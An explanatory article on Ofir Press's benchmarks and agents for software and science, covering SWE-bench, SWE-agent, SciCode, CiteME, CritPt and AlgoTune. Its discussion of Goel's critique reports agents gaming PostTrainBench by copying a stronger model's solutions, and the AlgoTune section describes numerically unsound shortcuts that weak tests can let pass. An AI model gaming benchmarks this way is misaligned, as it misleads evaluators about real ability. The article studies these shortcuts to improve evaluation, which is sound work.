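# Ofir Press's research on language agents for scientific and engineering work

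## What Press is trying to build, and why he starts with benchmarks

Ofir Press is a computer scientist who works on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets them write prose and computer code. Press earned his doctorate at the University of Washington and then was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton University. In his first papers, from 2016 on, he tried to improve the internal design of language models without making them larger or slower. He later turned to what the models could do, and with colleagues at Princeton he built SWE-bench, a test of whether AI systems can fix real bugs in open-source software.

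The last paper of Press's doctorate introduced "self-ask" prompting, in which a model writes and answers smaller questions before it answers the main one. Because the smaller questions appear in a fixed format, a search engine can answer them instead of the model. He regards this as an early precursor of today's web-browsing agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it issues a command, receives the result and chooses what to do next. The software that gives the model tools, returns results and runs the loop is called the scaffold, or harness.

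A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare systems. On SWE-bench the usual score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks for which a system's submitted code passes all the required tests.

### The goal in his own words

Press wrote on an earlier version of his personal web page that his aim was to "develop language model systems that can autonomously complete tasks end-to-end". Such a system would do all the work from the instruction to the finished result, without human help.

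In his talk *Towards Autonomous Language Model Systems*, Press (2025) asked whether language models could go beyond assisting people and complete entire tasks. He contrasted this goal with existing AI products such as GitHub Copilot, which assists programmers, and Google's AI Overviews, which assist people who are searching for something. A programmer who accepts or rejects each suggestion catches most errors on the spot, whereas a system that works alone has to detect its own errors and recover from them. Press gave the talk at Princeton in April 2025, a week after giving it at Harvard's Kempner Institute, and repeated it in May as a webinar for PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

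The earlier page lists three kinds of task: software engineering, making code run faster, and finding security vulnerabilities. Press wrote there that he focused mainly on coding because he believed it to be "currently the most important and challenging area in AI". He added that he occasionally worked on other things, such as answering complex questions.

That statement of aims doesn't mention science, and the abstract of the 2025 talk covers only software. The idea that Press is trying to automate science is therefore mostly an inference from his projects. He co-wrote SciCode, which he describes as "PhD-level physics coding"; CiteME, a test of finding the paper that a passage cites; and CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Of the ten recent benchmarks that Press lists on a later version of his page, six concern software, two (SciCode and CritPt) concern physics, and the other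 two cover web errands and video games. The inference has some support, since much scientific work consists of programming, and a system that took a physics problem from its statement to tested code would be completing a task in Press's sense. But he seems to treat physics as another source of hard tasks, and none of these statements sets out a plan for scientific discovery.

### Benchmarks, then agents, then training data

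On the earlier page, Press divided his work into three parts and gave examples of each. He builds benchmarks at or beyond the limit of what current systems can do, such as SWE-bench, SciCode and AlgoTune (which tests the ability to speed up programs). He develops agents, such as SWE-agent, that help frontier models (the strongest available at a given time) score better on those benchmarks. He also works on small models, as in SWE-smith, using fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task) and synthetic data (training material generated by software rather than written by hand).

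The agents and the training data both depend on the benchmarks. Press describes the two in nearly the same words, as ways to help models "do better on these benchmarks". The choice of benchmark therefore determines what the agents will become good at and what models need to learn from the training data, and a flaw in the benchmark carries over into both.

An agent can also influence the benchmark it is tested on. When SWE-bench came out, the best model resolved 1.96% of its tasks, and the low score discouraged other researchers. "People were afraid to even attempt it," Press recalls in Forward Future's *Revolutionizing Programming with SWE-bench and SWE-agent*, a write-up of an interview with him and his colleagues Carlos Jimenez and Kilian Lieret. The group then built SWE-agent, which resolved about 13%. According to Forward Future, that success brought new interest in the benchmark. Researchers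 may avoid a very hard benchmark until someone has partly succeeded at it, which is a practical reason for one group to build both the benchmark and an agent.

Training data extends the gains to models that cost less to run. A working agent can supply some of this data, since a smaller model can learn to imitate the records of the agent's successful runs.

The later version of Press's home page opens with "I push the frontier of AI capabilities" and says he does this by developing new benchmarks. It omits the earlier sentence about end-to-end tasks, puts his Princeton postdoc in the past tense, and mentions agents and synthetic data only in a single line, as things he and his collaborators "sometimes" make. This doesn't show that he has given up the older aim, since several of the newer benchmarks still consist of long tasks that a system must carry out alone. But he now presents mainly the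 benchmarks as his own contribution, while companies with far larger budgets build coding agents and train models for them.

Press names users for five of the ten benchmarks and gives no scores for any of the ten. SWE-bench has the longest list of users, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes SciCode and CritPt in its index. Press also notes, with some humour, that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used CritPt "once on Twitter". He claims more than 20 million downloads for SWE-bench, although an older paragraph further down the same page still gives the figure as 2 million.

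In the 2025 talk, Press argued that SWE-bench and SWE-agent show that academics "on tight budgets" can do a great deal to steer research towards systems that complete hard tasks by themselves. His argument depends on this kind of adoption. Training a frontier model takes a large company's money, but a small university group can write a test, and if the large companies adopt it, they will spend their own money on improving their scores.

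Downloads and lists of users show that people ran the test, but they are weaker evidence that it changed the field's direction, since companies had commercial reasons to want better coding models anyway. *State of Benchmarks*, an essay from outside the group, gives some support for that influence. It describes SWE-bench Verified, a vetted subset of 500 tasks, as the reference point for coding ability, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI still reported scores on it for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The essay also points out that readers take the score as a measure of coding ability in general, although the subset consists mainly of bug fixes in 12 Python projects, with one, Django, heavily represented. Academics who steer a field with a benchmark therefore also steer it towards the kinds of tasks the benchmark contains.

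### What Press looks for in a benchmark

Press set out his advice in a blog post, "How to Build Good Language Modeling Benchmarks". In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) date the post to 2024 and discuss its main criteria.

A benchmark should consist of natural tasks, ones that people actually do. Many benchmarks instead resemble IQ tests, in which models complete patterns in diagrams or answer multiple-choice logic puzzles. Another unnatural task is sorting sentences into 19 categories of sentiment, an academic exercise that hardly anyone needs to do. Multiple choice can also make a realistic subject unnatural. A patient who describes a sore elbow to a doctor does not supply a list of diagnoses to choose from. Developers who raise their scores on multiple-choice questions may only be fitting their models to the format.

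The tasks should also be useful. The test, as El Filali and Bedar report it, is whether a system that solved the benchmark would make a person more productive. Not everything people do passes this test. A machine that solved crosswords, for instance, would save nobody any work. SWE-bench meets both criteria. Its tasks are real issues from GitHub, where many programmers publish their code and users report faults in it, and fixing such faults is part of a programmer's everyday work.

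On this view, a benchmark also needs to be difficult. If the best model scores 80% at launch, the benchmark is already obsolete because of saturation, which is when top systems score too high for a benchmark to distinguish between them. El Filali and Bedar recommend that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch. *State of Benchmarks* quotes Press going further, telling designers to imagine systems "achieving -200% at launch", with questions "so hard that even if the models improve 3x they'll still get zero".

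No system can score below zero, so the negative number expresses how far models are from solving their first task. Every model may score 0% on two benchmarks, yet be a small improvement away from solving a task on one and years away on the other. Press is asking for benchmarks like the second.

He asks for so much because the field moves quickly. *State of Benchmarks* reports that ARC-AGI-1, a well-known set of visual puzzles, stayed hard for five years, while SWE-bench Verified became too easy for frontier models after about 15 months. Terminal Bench, which tests agents that work through a command line, had a second version within about six months of the first. Benchmarks on which models start with low scores have also become harder to make. In the discussion *are ai benchmarks doomed* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a speaker recalls that making a benchmark that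 started at zero used to be almost too easy. Now that coding agents work, designers have to be cleverer, and they sometimes misjudge which tasks are still hard.

Press also values low initial scores as evidence against contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. Critics often raise this objection to benchmarks built from public material. In a post on X, Press (2026) rejected it for SWE-bench and for ProgramBench, a newer coding benchmark. He argued that models cannot have memorised the answers because they scored close to 0% on both benchmarks at first. This inference is sound for the models that existed at launch, which failed even though the public code was available for training. It is much weaker for later models, whose developers could train on the published tasks on purpose or by accident. Press treats such cheating as a separate point.

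A score of exactly zero is hard to interpret because it provides no evidence that a system can solve such tasks or that the scoring software will accept a right answer. A score of 0.1% on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks provides some evidence of both, since it means one task was solved. El Filali and Bedar advise evaluators who see 0% across many attempts to suspect broken tasks or broken scoring before they blame the model. This advice is in some tension with the "-200%" ideal. A critic in *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* also worries that a model's zero is not very informative if people would score zero too.

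Using natural tasks partly addresses both complaints. Every SWE-bench task is based on a fault that a programmer repaired, so the repair is known to be possible. Designers who contrive puzzles to get low scores can't be sure the puzzles are solvable, so Press's advice on difficulty is safest when combined with his advice on naturalness.

### Goel's objection

Shashwat Goel, a researcher who also builds datasets and benchmarks, thinks the advice on launch scores misleads designers. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (June 2026, written as shash42), he criticizes the common practice of getting a low score by collecting candidate tasks, running a strong model on them and discarding every task it solves.

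Suppose a model solves 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks, and the designer keeps only the 300 it failed. The model scores 0% on this benchmark. A second model also solves 70% of such tasks. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it should solve 70% of the 300, or 210 tasks. The benchmark's best score would then rise from 0% to 70%, even though the second model is no better than the first.

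Goel acknowledges that the independence assumption is false. Models tend to fail on the same things, and many of the discarded tasks may have been easier for any model. If the two models failed on exactly the same tasks, the second would score 0% like the first. Real cases fall between full independence and full overlap, and the effect is still large under a milder assumption. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 tasks are beyond both models, and each model has a seven-in-eight chance of solving any one of the other 800. Each still solves 700 on average. The first model's 300 failures are then the 200 impossible tasks and about 100 that it missed by bad luck. The second model will solve about 87 of those 100 and score 29% on the 300 tasks, again with no gain in ability.

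The arithmetic applies only when designers select tasks because a model failed them, not when the tasks were hard to begin with. Goel says he doesn't object to hard benchmarks that give the field a goal. He wants designers to know what makes the tasks they keep harder than the ones they drop, and whether that difference is the ability they meant to measure.

His broader complaint is about shortcuts, strategies that raise the score without the ability the designer meant to test. In MMMU Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, a solver could get at least half of the questions right without the image. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model. In most runs, the two best agents found worked solutions from a stronger model and trained the small one to copy them. Many people read the results as a sign of how close AI is to improving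 itself, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy from. Such weaknesses may not show in the launch score, so Goel wants designers to build benchmarks where scores stay low even after someone has tried hard to raise them by any available means. He suggests that a designer imagine training a model on similar tasks until it scores 90%, and then ask what that model would still be unable to do.

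This is the more serious of the two complaints for Press's programme, because in its second and third parts he deliberately tries to raise scores on the benchmarks from the first. A shortcut in the benchmark could end up in the agent's design and in the small model's training. But trying to raise scores can also reveal shortcuts, as long as someone reads what the agent did as well as its score. Goel also concedes that Press saw the problem early. The blog post warns about unintended shortcuts, but only under "Bonus and other guidelines", a section that Goel thinks people now overlook.

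## Tests of scientific work: SciCode, CiteME and CritPt

Press helped create three scientific benchmarks, SciCode, CiteME and CritPt, each of which tests one part of a researcher's job. He was one of 30 authors on SciCode and one of more than 60 contributors to CritPt. On CiteME, he and Matthias Bethge of the Tübingen AI Center were the two senior authors.

### From laboratory scripts to SciCode problems

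Researchers often write a script to simulate a system, use it for a paper and never publish the code. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024) built their benchmark, *SciCode*, mainly from such scripts, partly because language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They chose the scripts that demanded the most scientific knowledge.

Scientists turned each script into a main problem and split it into subproblems, much as they would divide the work themselves. This produced 80 main problems with 338 subproblems in total. Half of the main problems have three subproblems or fewer, and the longest has 15. Of the 80 main problems, 37 are in physics, 14 in mathematics, 13 in materials science, and eight each in chemistry and biology. The test uses 65 of them, and developers can use the other 15 for practice.

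At each step, the model receives a task description, the first line of a Python function, a description of the function's inputs and outputs, and the code from earlier steps. In the standard setup, that earlier code is the model's own, including any mistakes. The model writes the function in a single reply, so SciCode in this form tests a model without the agent's ability to run and correct its code. An easier setup adds scientific background, such as the relevant formulas, which the scientists wrote for each step.

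Software then runs the function on fixed inputs and compares its output with the output of the scientists' own solution, allowing for small numerical differences. Other tests check whether the code reproduces known scientific results. For example, a simulation of the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, has to show a phase transition at a temperature of about 2.269 in the model's units. At least two scientists from the same field checked each problem, and one from another field checked that the question was clear. The team also had GPT-4 attempt the problems and used its answers to find ambiguities and weak tests.

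### One problem, step by step

One problem concerns the Haldane model, which describes electrons hopping between the sites of a honeycomb lattice. F. D. M. Haldane used it in 1988 to show that a material could have a quantum Hall effect without the strong magnetic field that the effect normally requires. In this effect, sideways conductance takes exact, stepped values. An integer called the Chern number labels the possible states of the material, and the main problem is to map this number over a range of settings.

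The first function returns the Hamiltonian, the matrix that determines the electrons' possible energies at a given momentum. It is a 2 × 2 matrix because the honeycomb has two kinds of site. Its entries depend on the strengths of hopping to the nearest sites (t₁) and next-nearest sites (t₂), a phase φ for the longer hops, and an energy m that separates the two kinds of site.

The second function computes the Chern number. It divides the range of momenta into small squares. At each corner, it finds an eigenvector of the Hamiltonian, which describes the electron's state there. It then multiplies the phase factors between successive corners around each square, and the logarithm of the product is the flux through that square. The Chern number is the sum of the fluxes divided by 2πi, which should be very close to a whole number.

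The third function repeats the calculation while m/t₂ runs from −6 to 6 and φ from −π to π. With 40 values of each, it returns a table of 1,600 Chern numbers. In theory, the Chern number changes where m/t₂ equals ±3√3 sin φ, which stays within about ±5.2, so the sweep covers the whole boundary. The tests check the table against known physics. When m is zero, the Chern number should be 1 for positive φ and −1 for negative φ, and changing t₁ should make no difference.

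A wrong sign in the first function can make all the later results wrong, even if the other two functions are correct. The second step also doesn't specify which of the model's two energy bands to use, and the bands have opposite Chern numbers. Most physicists would use the lower band, but a solver who chose differently from the scientists would get every sign reversed and fail, even if the calculation was sound.

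### Why whole problems are so much harder

A model gets credit for a main problem only if every step passes. If a problem has five steps and the model has an 80% chance of solving each one, independently of the others, its chance of solving all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% per step, the chance rises to about 77%.

The steps in a real problem depend on each other. Someone who understands the first step of a calculation will probably understand the next, and an early mistake often ruins the later steps. Failures therefore cluster in the same problems, which leaves more problems fully solved than the formula predicts. Still, the gap between subproblem and main problem scores is large. In the standard setup at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 26.0% of the subproblems but only 4.6% of the main problems, or three out of 65. GPT-4o solved 25.0% of the subproblems and one main problem.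 With the scientists' background, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 35.4% of the subproblems and 12.3% of the main problems. OpenAI's o1-preview later solved 7.7% of the main problems without background, according to SciCode's *Leaderboard*.

### A plateau that came from the test

Two years later the scores were much higher but had almost stopped rising. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 62.0%, narrowly the highest it had measured on SciCode. As Epoch AI explains, this figure is the share of subproblems solved, so the comparable launch score is 26.0%, not 4.6%. In July the leading models had been within four points of one another, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 56%, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

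Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, traced the plateau mostly to faults in the benchmark. They checked all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which could cause a correct solution to fail. These 192 defects affected 58 of the 64 main problems that the team could repair. The team dropped the remaining problem because its wording did not determine a unique answer.

The most common scientific fault was an unstated convention, as in the Haldane problem. Another problem asks for a standard matrix factorization that uses a series of reflections to turn entries into zeros. The final reflection has no entries left to remove and only flips two signs that cancel out. The factorization is valid with or without this step, but the test accepted only one version. In other cases the scientists' reference answer was wrong, or a solver could match it only by drawing random numbers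 in the same order. About four in five of the harmful defects took specialist knowledge to spot, which helps explain why three rounds of review missed them.

The team then ran twelve models on the original and corrected versions, giving them the scientific background both times. The table compares the best scores from these runs with the best scores at launch. The scores in the two columns don't always come from the same model.

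| Version and year | Background given? | Best subproblem score | Best main-problem score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original, 2024 | No | 26.0% | 4.6% |
| Original, 2024 | Yes | 35.4% | 12.3% |
| Original, 2026 | Yes | 60.3% | 26.6% |
| Corrected, 2026 | Yes | 98.3% | 92.2% |
| Corrected, 2026 | No | 82.6% | 65.6% |

The rise from 12.3% to 92.2% does not measure how much the models improved, because the 2024 models faced the same defects and Hu and colleagues did not rerun them on the corrected problems. In the procedure they describe, a step can also call the scientists' solutions to earlier steps, whereas the models at launch had to build on their own code. Most of the 2026 scores come from single runs, so small differences between models mean little. Some of the added wording may also have made problems easier, although the team says it added only what a well-posed problem needs, and a second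 expert checked each change. Even so, all twelve models gained at least 29 points on subproblems, which is too much to attribute to chance.

The audit also qualifies Press's preference for natural tasks. A working script shows that a problem has a solution, but the written question may still omit something a solver needs. The scientists who wrote the scripts knew their own conventions and could easily forget to state them.

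Models come close to saturating the corrected benchmark when they receive the background, but less so without it. The team studied 31 steps that at least two of three leading models failed without the background and solved with it. In one, the problem stated an unusual form of an equation, and all three models replaced it with the textbook version. That is a worrying mistake for research, where the departure from the textbook is often what is being studied. In another step the models got a specialist fact wrong, and elsewhere they knew the method but made bookkeeping errors.

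Artificial Analysis (2026) made its own fix on 4 September, when it changed its grading so that slow but correct code would no longer fail. It has since dropped SciCode from its main index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, at least half of the index's science score now comes from tests in which agents carry out research tasks in a terminal.

### CiteME: finding the paper behind a claim

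CiteME tests whether a system can read a passage from a machine-learning paper with one citation removed and name the missing work. In *CiteME*, Ori Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) first looked at four existing datasets of this kind and judged only about a fifth of the passages to be reasonable tests. Many passages could have been citing any of several papers. Others made no traceable claim, such as a remark that the experiments used another paper's settings, and some gave away the answer by naming the authors or the system.

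Four graduate students therefore chose new passages by hand. Each passage had to point to a single paper and give enough context for a reader to find it, and at least two of the students had to approve it. The team then ran GPT-4o on every passage five times without internet access and discarded the 124 it answered correctly, leaving 130.

Goel criticizes this kind of filtering. With neither tools nor a worked example, GPT-4o scored 0% on the final set by design, while Claude 3 Opus scored 15.1%. This difference doesn't show that Claude is the better model. But the filter was sensible here, because a model without internet access can only name papers it remembers, so the discarded passages were those that needed no search.

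CiteAgent, the team's own system, gives a language model three commands. The model can search Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and receive the top ten results with their abstracts. It can also read the full text of a paper, or select a paper as its answer, which ends the run. The software hides the paper the passage came from and anything published later. After each result, the model writes down its reasoning and chooses the next command, and after 14 actions it must give an answer. The prompt is modeled on SWE-agent's and includes a worked example of a search.

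Models working alone found between 4.2% and 18.5% of the papers, excluding GPT-4o, whose score was zero by design. CiteAgent with GPT-4o found 35.3%. Without the ability to read papers, it still found 29.4%, so most of the benefit came from searching. The worked example helped GPT-4o but not the other models. Llama 3 fell from 21.0% to 2.5% because its context window was too short to hold the example.

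Human experts found 69.7% of the papers, taking 38 seconds on average. They had at most two minutes per passage, and when two experts tried the same passage, at least one was right 93% of the time, so the human score could probably be higher. The team examined 50 of CiteAgent's failures and found that the agent had misread the passage in half of them. One passage said that Reed and colleagues had trained a "conditional GAN", a type of image generator, and the missing citation came right after those words. The agent searched for Reed's name and topic, although the citation was for the generator.

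CiteME appears to have no published scores for 2026 models. Artificial Analysis doesn't run the test, and Press leaves it off his list of ten recent benchmarks. The 35.3% is a 2024 result for GPT-4o and is weak evidence of what current agents can do, especially now that web search is a standard tool.

### CritPt: physics without a published answer

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced CritPt, which poses each research problem as a whole, whereas SciCode gives the solver a plan, one function at a time. Physicists wrote 71 challenges on the scale of a first research project and left them unpublished to keep them out of models' training data. According to Epoch AI, experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each challenge. The answers are formulas, Python functions or arrays of numbers, which software can check and a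 model is unlikely to guess. The challenges break down into about 190 smaller checkpoints, but the main score counts only final answers.

When CritPt launched, GPT-5 was the best model tested, solving roughly 5% of the challenges on its own and about 10% with tools for running code. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 35.7% on 70 challenges without an agent scaffold.

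The benchmark's designers have since released a revised version in which models can run code. Seven leading models each solved the same 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, so each scored at least 43%, more than the best score on the original. Corrections to the problems could have raised scores, as they did for SciCode, and so could the ability to run code. Artificial Analysis now counts only the other 40 problems in its index. This filter is milder than CiteME's because it removes problems that every leading model can solve, which no longer help to rank those models.

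### From single tasks to whole projects

Ziru Chen and colleagues argued in *ScienceAgentBench* (2024) that researchers should test agents on the individual tasks in a scientific workflow before claiming that agents can automate the whole workflow. Their benchmark has 102 tasks from 44 published papers in four fields, and each requires the agent to write a complete program to analyse data. With three attempts at each task, the best agent in their main experiments solved 32.4%. An agent that fails about two-thirds of the tasks can't be trusted with a whole project, so they had a strong argument against the bolder claims of 2024.

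Models now pass many such tests, but success on single tasks doesn't establish that a model can carry out a whole research project. In SciCode, scientists chose the question, divided it into steps and specified each function. CiteME's designers made sure that one right paper existed, and CritPt's physicists already knew the answers to their questions. A researcher has to decide which question is worth months of work, and has no hidden test to show whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug.

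A "shadow evaluation" study from July 2026 came closer to testing the whole research process. AI agents worked for six days with $3,000 in model credits, and people who had recently done research of their own graded the results. The graders' papers were still unpublished, so the agents could not look them up. The agents completed the engineering, but both of their papers were rejected.

Four months later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published much more impressive AI research: a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had known since 1995 how to achieve this using random choices, but whether it could be done without them had been an open question for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's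 November 2026 blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three researchers credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and verified, simplified and clarified the result themselves.

Both findings can be true because the two tasks required different work from the AI. Specialists already agreed on the importance of the spanning-tree problem and on what would count as a solution, and they could check a proposed proof line by line, however the model had found it. A research paper starts without that agreement, so its author has to choose which results to pursue and convince other specialists that the evidence supports the conclusions, and working code is not enough to do either.

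The shadow evaluation's results include failures, whereas researchers who give a model open problems usually publish only the ones it solves. A model can therefore produce a few remarkable proofs and still have a low success rate. But two papers are a very small sample. The July study may also understate what current systems can do, because its agents could not have used GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

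## Agents and tests for engineering work: SWE-agent and AlgoTune

Bug fixes are easier to check than research papers because programmers who fix a bug often add a test that would catch it if it came back. Press and his colleagues used such tests to score solutions in SWE-bench, then built SWE-agent to attempt the benchmark. He is one of seven authors on each paper.

### How a repaired bug becomes a task

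Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, to 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests on the code before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

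For each task, a system receives the issue and the whole project as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. The average issue is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, of which the maintainers' fix changed about 33. A patch succeeds only if the failing tests now pass and the tests of existing behaviour, of which a typical task has about 50, still pass. A patch can differ completely from the maintainers' fix and still succeed.

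When SWE-bench launched, the models could not explore the project. A search program picked out files whose wording resembled the issue, and the model wrote its patch in a single reply. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45, a result that discouraged other researchers. When the team gave it the files that the maintainers had edited, it solved only 4.8%, so finding the right file was just part of the difficulty.

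### One run of SWE-agent

SWE-agent lets the model explore, try things and see the results. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the full record of a run in which GPT-4 Turbo fixed a bug in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. A program normally asks for a page with the method GET. Other software had supplied that word as raw bytes, which Python displays as b'GET', and Requests converted it to text that included the b and the quotation marks. No web server recognises a method of that name, so the request failed.

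On each turn, the model writes a short note on its reasoning and then one command. The issue named the file, sessions.py, so the agent searched for it and found two copies. One seemed to be left over from building the library, and the agent opened the other. The viewer showed only the first 100 of its 671 lines, so the agent searched within the file, found the faulty line at number 428 and jumped there. It replaced the line with code that first decodes any bytes into ordinary text. It then created a short script that sends a request with b'GET', ran it and got back 200, the code for success. Finally, it deleted the script and submitted the patch with its tenth command.

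The patch passed the hidden tests, but the agent's own check was weak. The agent was instructed to reproduce the bug before fixing it, but it ran the script only afterwards, so the successful request could not show that the fix had worked. The maintainers fixed the bug more simply, by calling an existing library function that did the same conversion. That function's name appeared in the first 100 lines the agent had opened. Yang and colleagues comment that ignoring such functions could make code harder to maintain.

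### An interface designed for a model

The commands in this run are part of what Yang and colleagues call an agent-computer interface. A person can skim past irrelevant text, but a model has to process all of it, which costs money and can distract the model. The interface therefore displays 100 lines of a file at a time. A search returns at most 50 results, and if there are more, the agent has to make its search more specific. The software also shortens all but the five most recent outputs to one line each.

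The editor includes a linter, a program that spots errors in code without running it. If an edit would introduce a syntax error or an undefined name, the editor rejects it and returns the error message, the code as it would have looked and the original code. As a result, an agent sometimes has to make changes in a particular order. For instance, it can't delete an input from a function's first line while the lines below still use it.

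With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of SWE-bench, or 286 tasks. The best earlier system, Claude 3 Opus writing a patch in one reply, had solved 3.8%. To find out what each part of the interface contributed, the team removed or changed one part at a time and ran the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks.

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Standard version | 18.0% |
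| No edit command, only ordinary shell tools | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| Search that displays one result at a time | 12.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| File view of 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File view of the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history of earlier outputs | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the instructions | 16.3% |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the agent had to rewrite whole files or use a text-replacement tool that doesn't confirm what it changed. More surprisingly, a badly designed search tool was worse than none. When it showed results one by one, as many editors for people do, the agent tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget.

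Six runs of the standard version scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so the five-task drop from removing the worked example could be mostly chance. The larger drops are too big to be mostly chance. The runs also differed in which tasks they solved, and 32.7% of the tasks were solved in at least one of the six runs.

On the same 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% when it wrote a patch in one reply, 11.0% when it could use an ordinary Linux shell (the text window in which programmers type commands), and 18.0% when it used SWE-agent's interface. Slightly more than half of the total gain therefore came from letting the model run commands and read the results, and the rest came from the tools designed for it.

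### Why 100 lines of Python were enough

In July 2025, the group released mini-SWE-agent, which, according to the SWE-bench website, scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified with 100 lines of Python. The model works only through shell commands, with no file viewer, search commands or linter. This design is close to that of the plain-shell agent that SWE-agent had beaten a year earlier.

The 65% isn't directly comparable with SWE-agent's 12.47%, because both the tasks and the models differ. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) gives more comparable scores. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent solved 23.0% of the tasks with GPT-4o, 33.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 58.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. SWE-agent also changed somewhat over that period, but a much simpler scaffold succeeded a few months later, which suggests that better models account for most of the rise.

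The failures in the original SWE-agent study help explain this. In just over half of its runs on the full benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo made at least one edit that the linter rejected. After one rejection, its chance of eventually getting the edit right fell from about 90% to 57%. A model that rarely makes these mistakes needs a linter less. The team also used GPT-4o to sort the failed runs on SWE-bench Lite by cause, and it classified about half as wrong or overly narrow repairs. A better file viewer does little to help an agent that has already found the right place to edit but writes an incorrect fix.

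Scaffolds still mattered, though. The *SWE-smith* paper lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as solving 33.6% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent but 53.0% in OpenHands, another open-source scaffold. This made it hard to compare models, since a high score could reflect either the model or the software around it. The SWE-bench team now runs every model in mini-SWE-agent for one of its leaderboards, so that differences in score come from the models.

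Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much broader comparison, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, which ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. Each model worked in two scaffolds, one made by its own developer and one common to all. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. That ratio depends on what they compared, since the models ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to the strongest available in early 2026, whereas all four scaffolds were competent. A developer who already has the best model can still gain from a better scaffold, and may have no other way to improve the score.

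### Manufacturing bugs to train smaller models

SWE-smith produces training data, the third part of Press's programme. SWE-bench's method yields few tasks because most pull requests fail its filters and each remaining task needs its own working installation of an old version of the project. SWE-smith starts from one working installation of a project and adds many different bugs to its code. A language model rewrites functions badly or undoes past repairs, while simpler software deletes a condition or swaps an operator. Some tasks combine several bugs. The system keeps a bug only if it makes a previously passing test fail. A language model then writes a realistic issue describing the bug.

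The team made 50,137 tasks in this way from 128 projects, none of them among the 12 in SWE-bench. This took $1,360 and about 20 hours of one author's work. The team then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 8,686 of the tasks in SWE-agent, some of them more than once, and about 36% of the attempts succeeded. It used records of 5,016 successful runs to fine-tune a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 33.4 points to 40.2%, which was the highest at the time for a model with public parameters but 18 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score.

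### AlgoTune: making working code faster

AlgoTune, released in 2025, gives an agent working code to speed up, so its tasks have no fixed endpoint, unlike SWE-bench tasks, which are either solved or not. According to Epoch AI, it has 154 tasks from experts in mathematics, physics, computer science and machine learning, including file compression, encryption and standard matrix calculations. Each task has a reference solver, a working program that usually uses a well-known library such as SciPy. The benchmark's own agent, AlgoTuner, edits the code, runs it, measures which parts take the most time and checks the output on tests it has not seen. When its budget runs out, it submits the fastest version that passed.

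*RL4RLA* (2026), a paper on finding new algorithms for matrix problems, runs AlgoTuner on its own tasks, which show how the correctness check limits what an agent can do. In one task, a least-squares problem, the program is given a matrix A and a vector b and must find the x that brings Ax as close as possible to b. The reference solver calls a standard SciPy function. A common shortcut is to solve the smaller system AᵀAx = Aᵀb, which is usually faster when A has many more rows than columns. But this squares the condition number, which measures how much small errors in the input can grow in the answer. A condition number of 10⁸ for A becomes 10¹⁶ for AᵀA. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so the answer may have no correct digits left. Whether the shortcut passes depends on whether the tests include such matrices.

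A program's output has to be checked before its speed is measured, since a program that gives wrong answers can be arbitrarily fast. On AlgoTune tasks, the search system in *EPOCH* (2026) checks the output, runs the program once to warm up, and then times it over three repetitions. The speedup is the reference solver's time divided by the new program's time, so cutting ten seconds to four gives a speedup of 2.5.

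AlgoTune combines the speedups with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of one over each speedup. For speedups of 1 and 3, this gives 2 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 1.5, whereas the ordinary average is 2. The lower figure better reflects the time saved. If both reference programs take three seconds, the new programs take three seconds and one second, so the total falls from six seconds to four, a speedup of 1.5.

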